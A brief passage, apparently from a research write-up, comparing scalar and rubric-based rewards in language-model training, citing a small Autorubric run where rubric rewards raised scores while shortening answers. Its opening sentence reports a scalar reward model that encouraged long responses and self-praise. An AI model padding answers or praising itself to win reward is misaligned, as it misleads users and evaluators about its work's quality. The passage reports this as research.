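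The scalar model of Jia and colleagues also encouraged long responses and self-praise, but the cause is easier to find and correct in a rubric. Rubric rewards do not always make responses longer. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a run that trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on instruction-following prompts with about seven expert-written criteria each. The number of validation responses with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, while average length fell from 1,097 tokens to 733. The run lasted only 50 steps, so longer training might have changed the result. But short lists of specific instructions probably encourage added text less than medical rubrics that reward dozens of separate facts.
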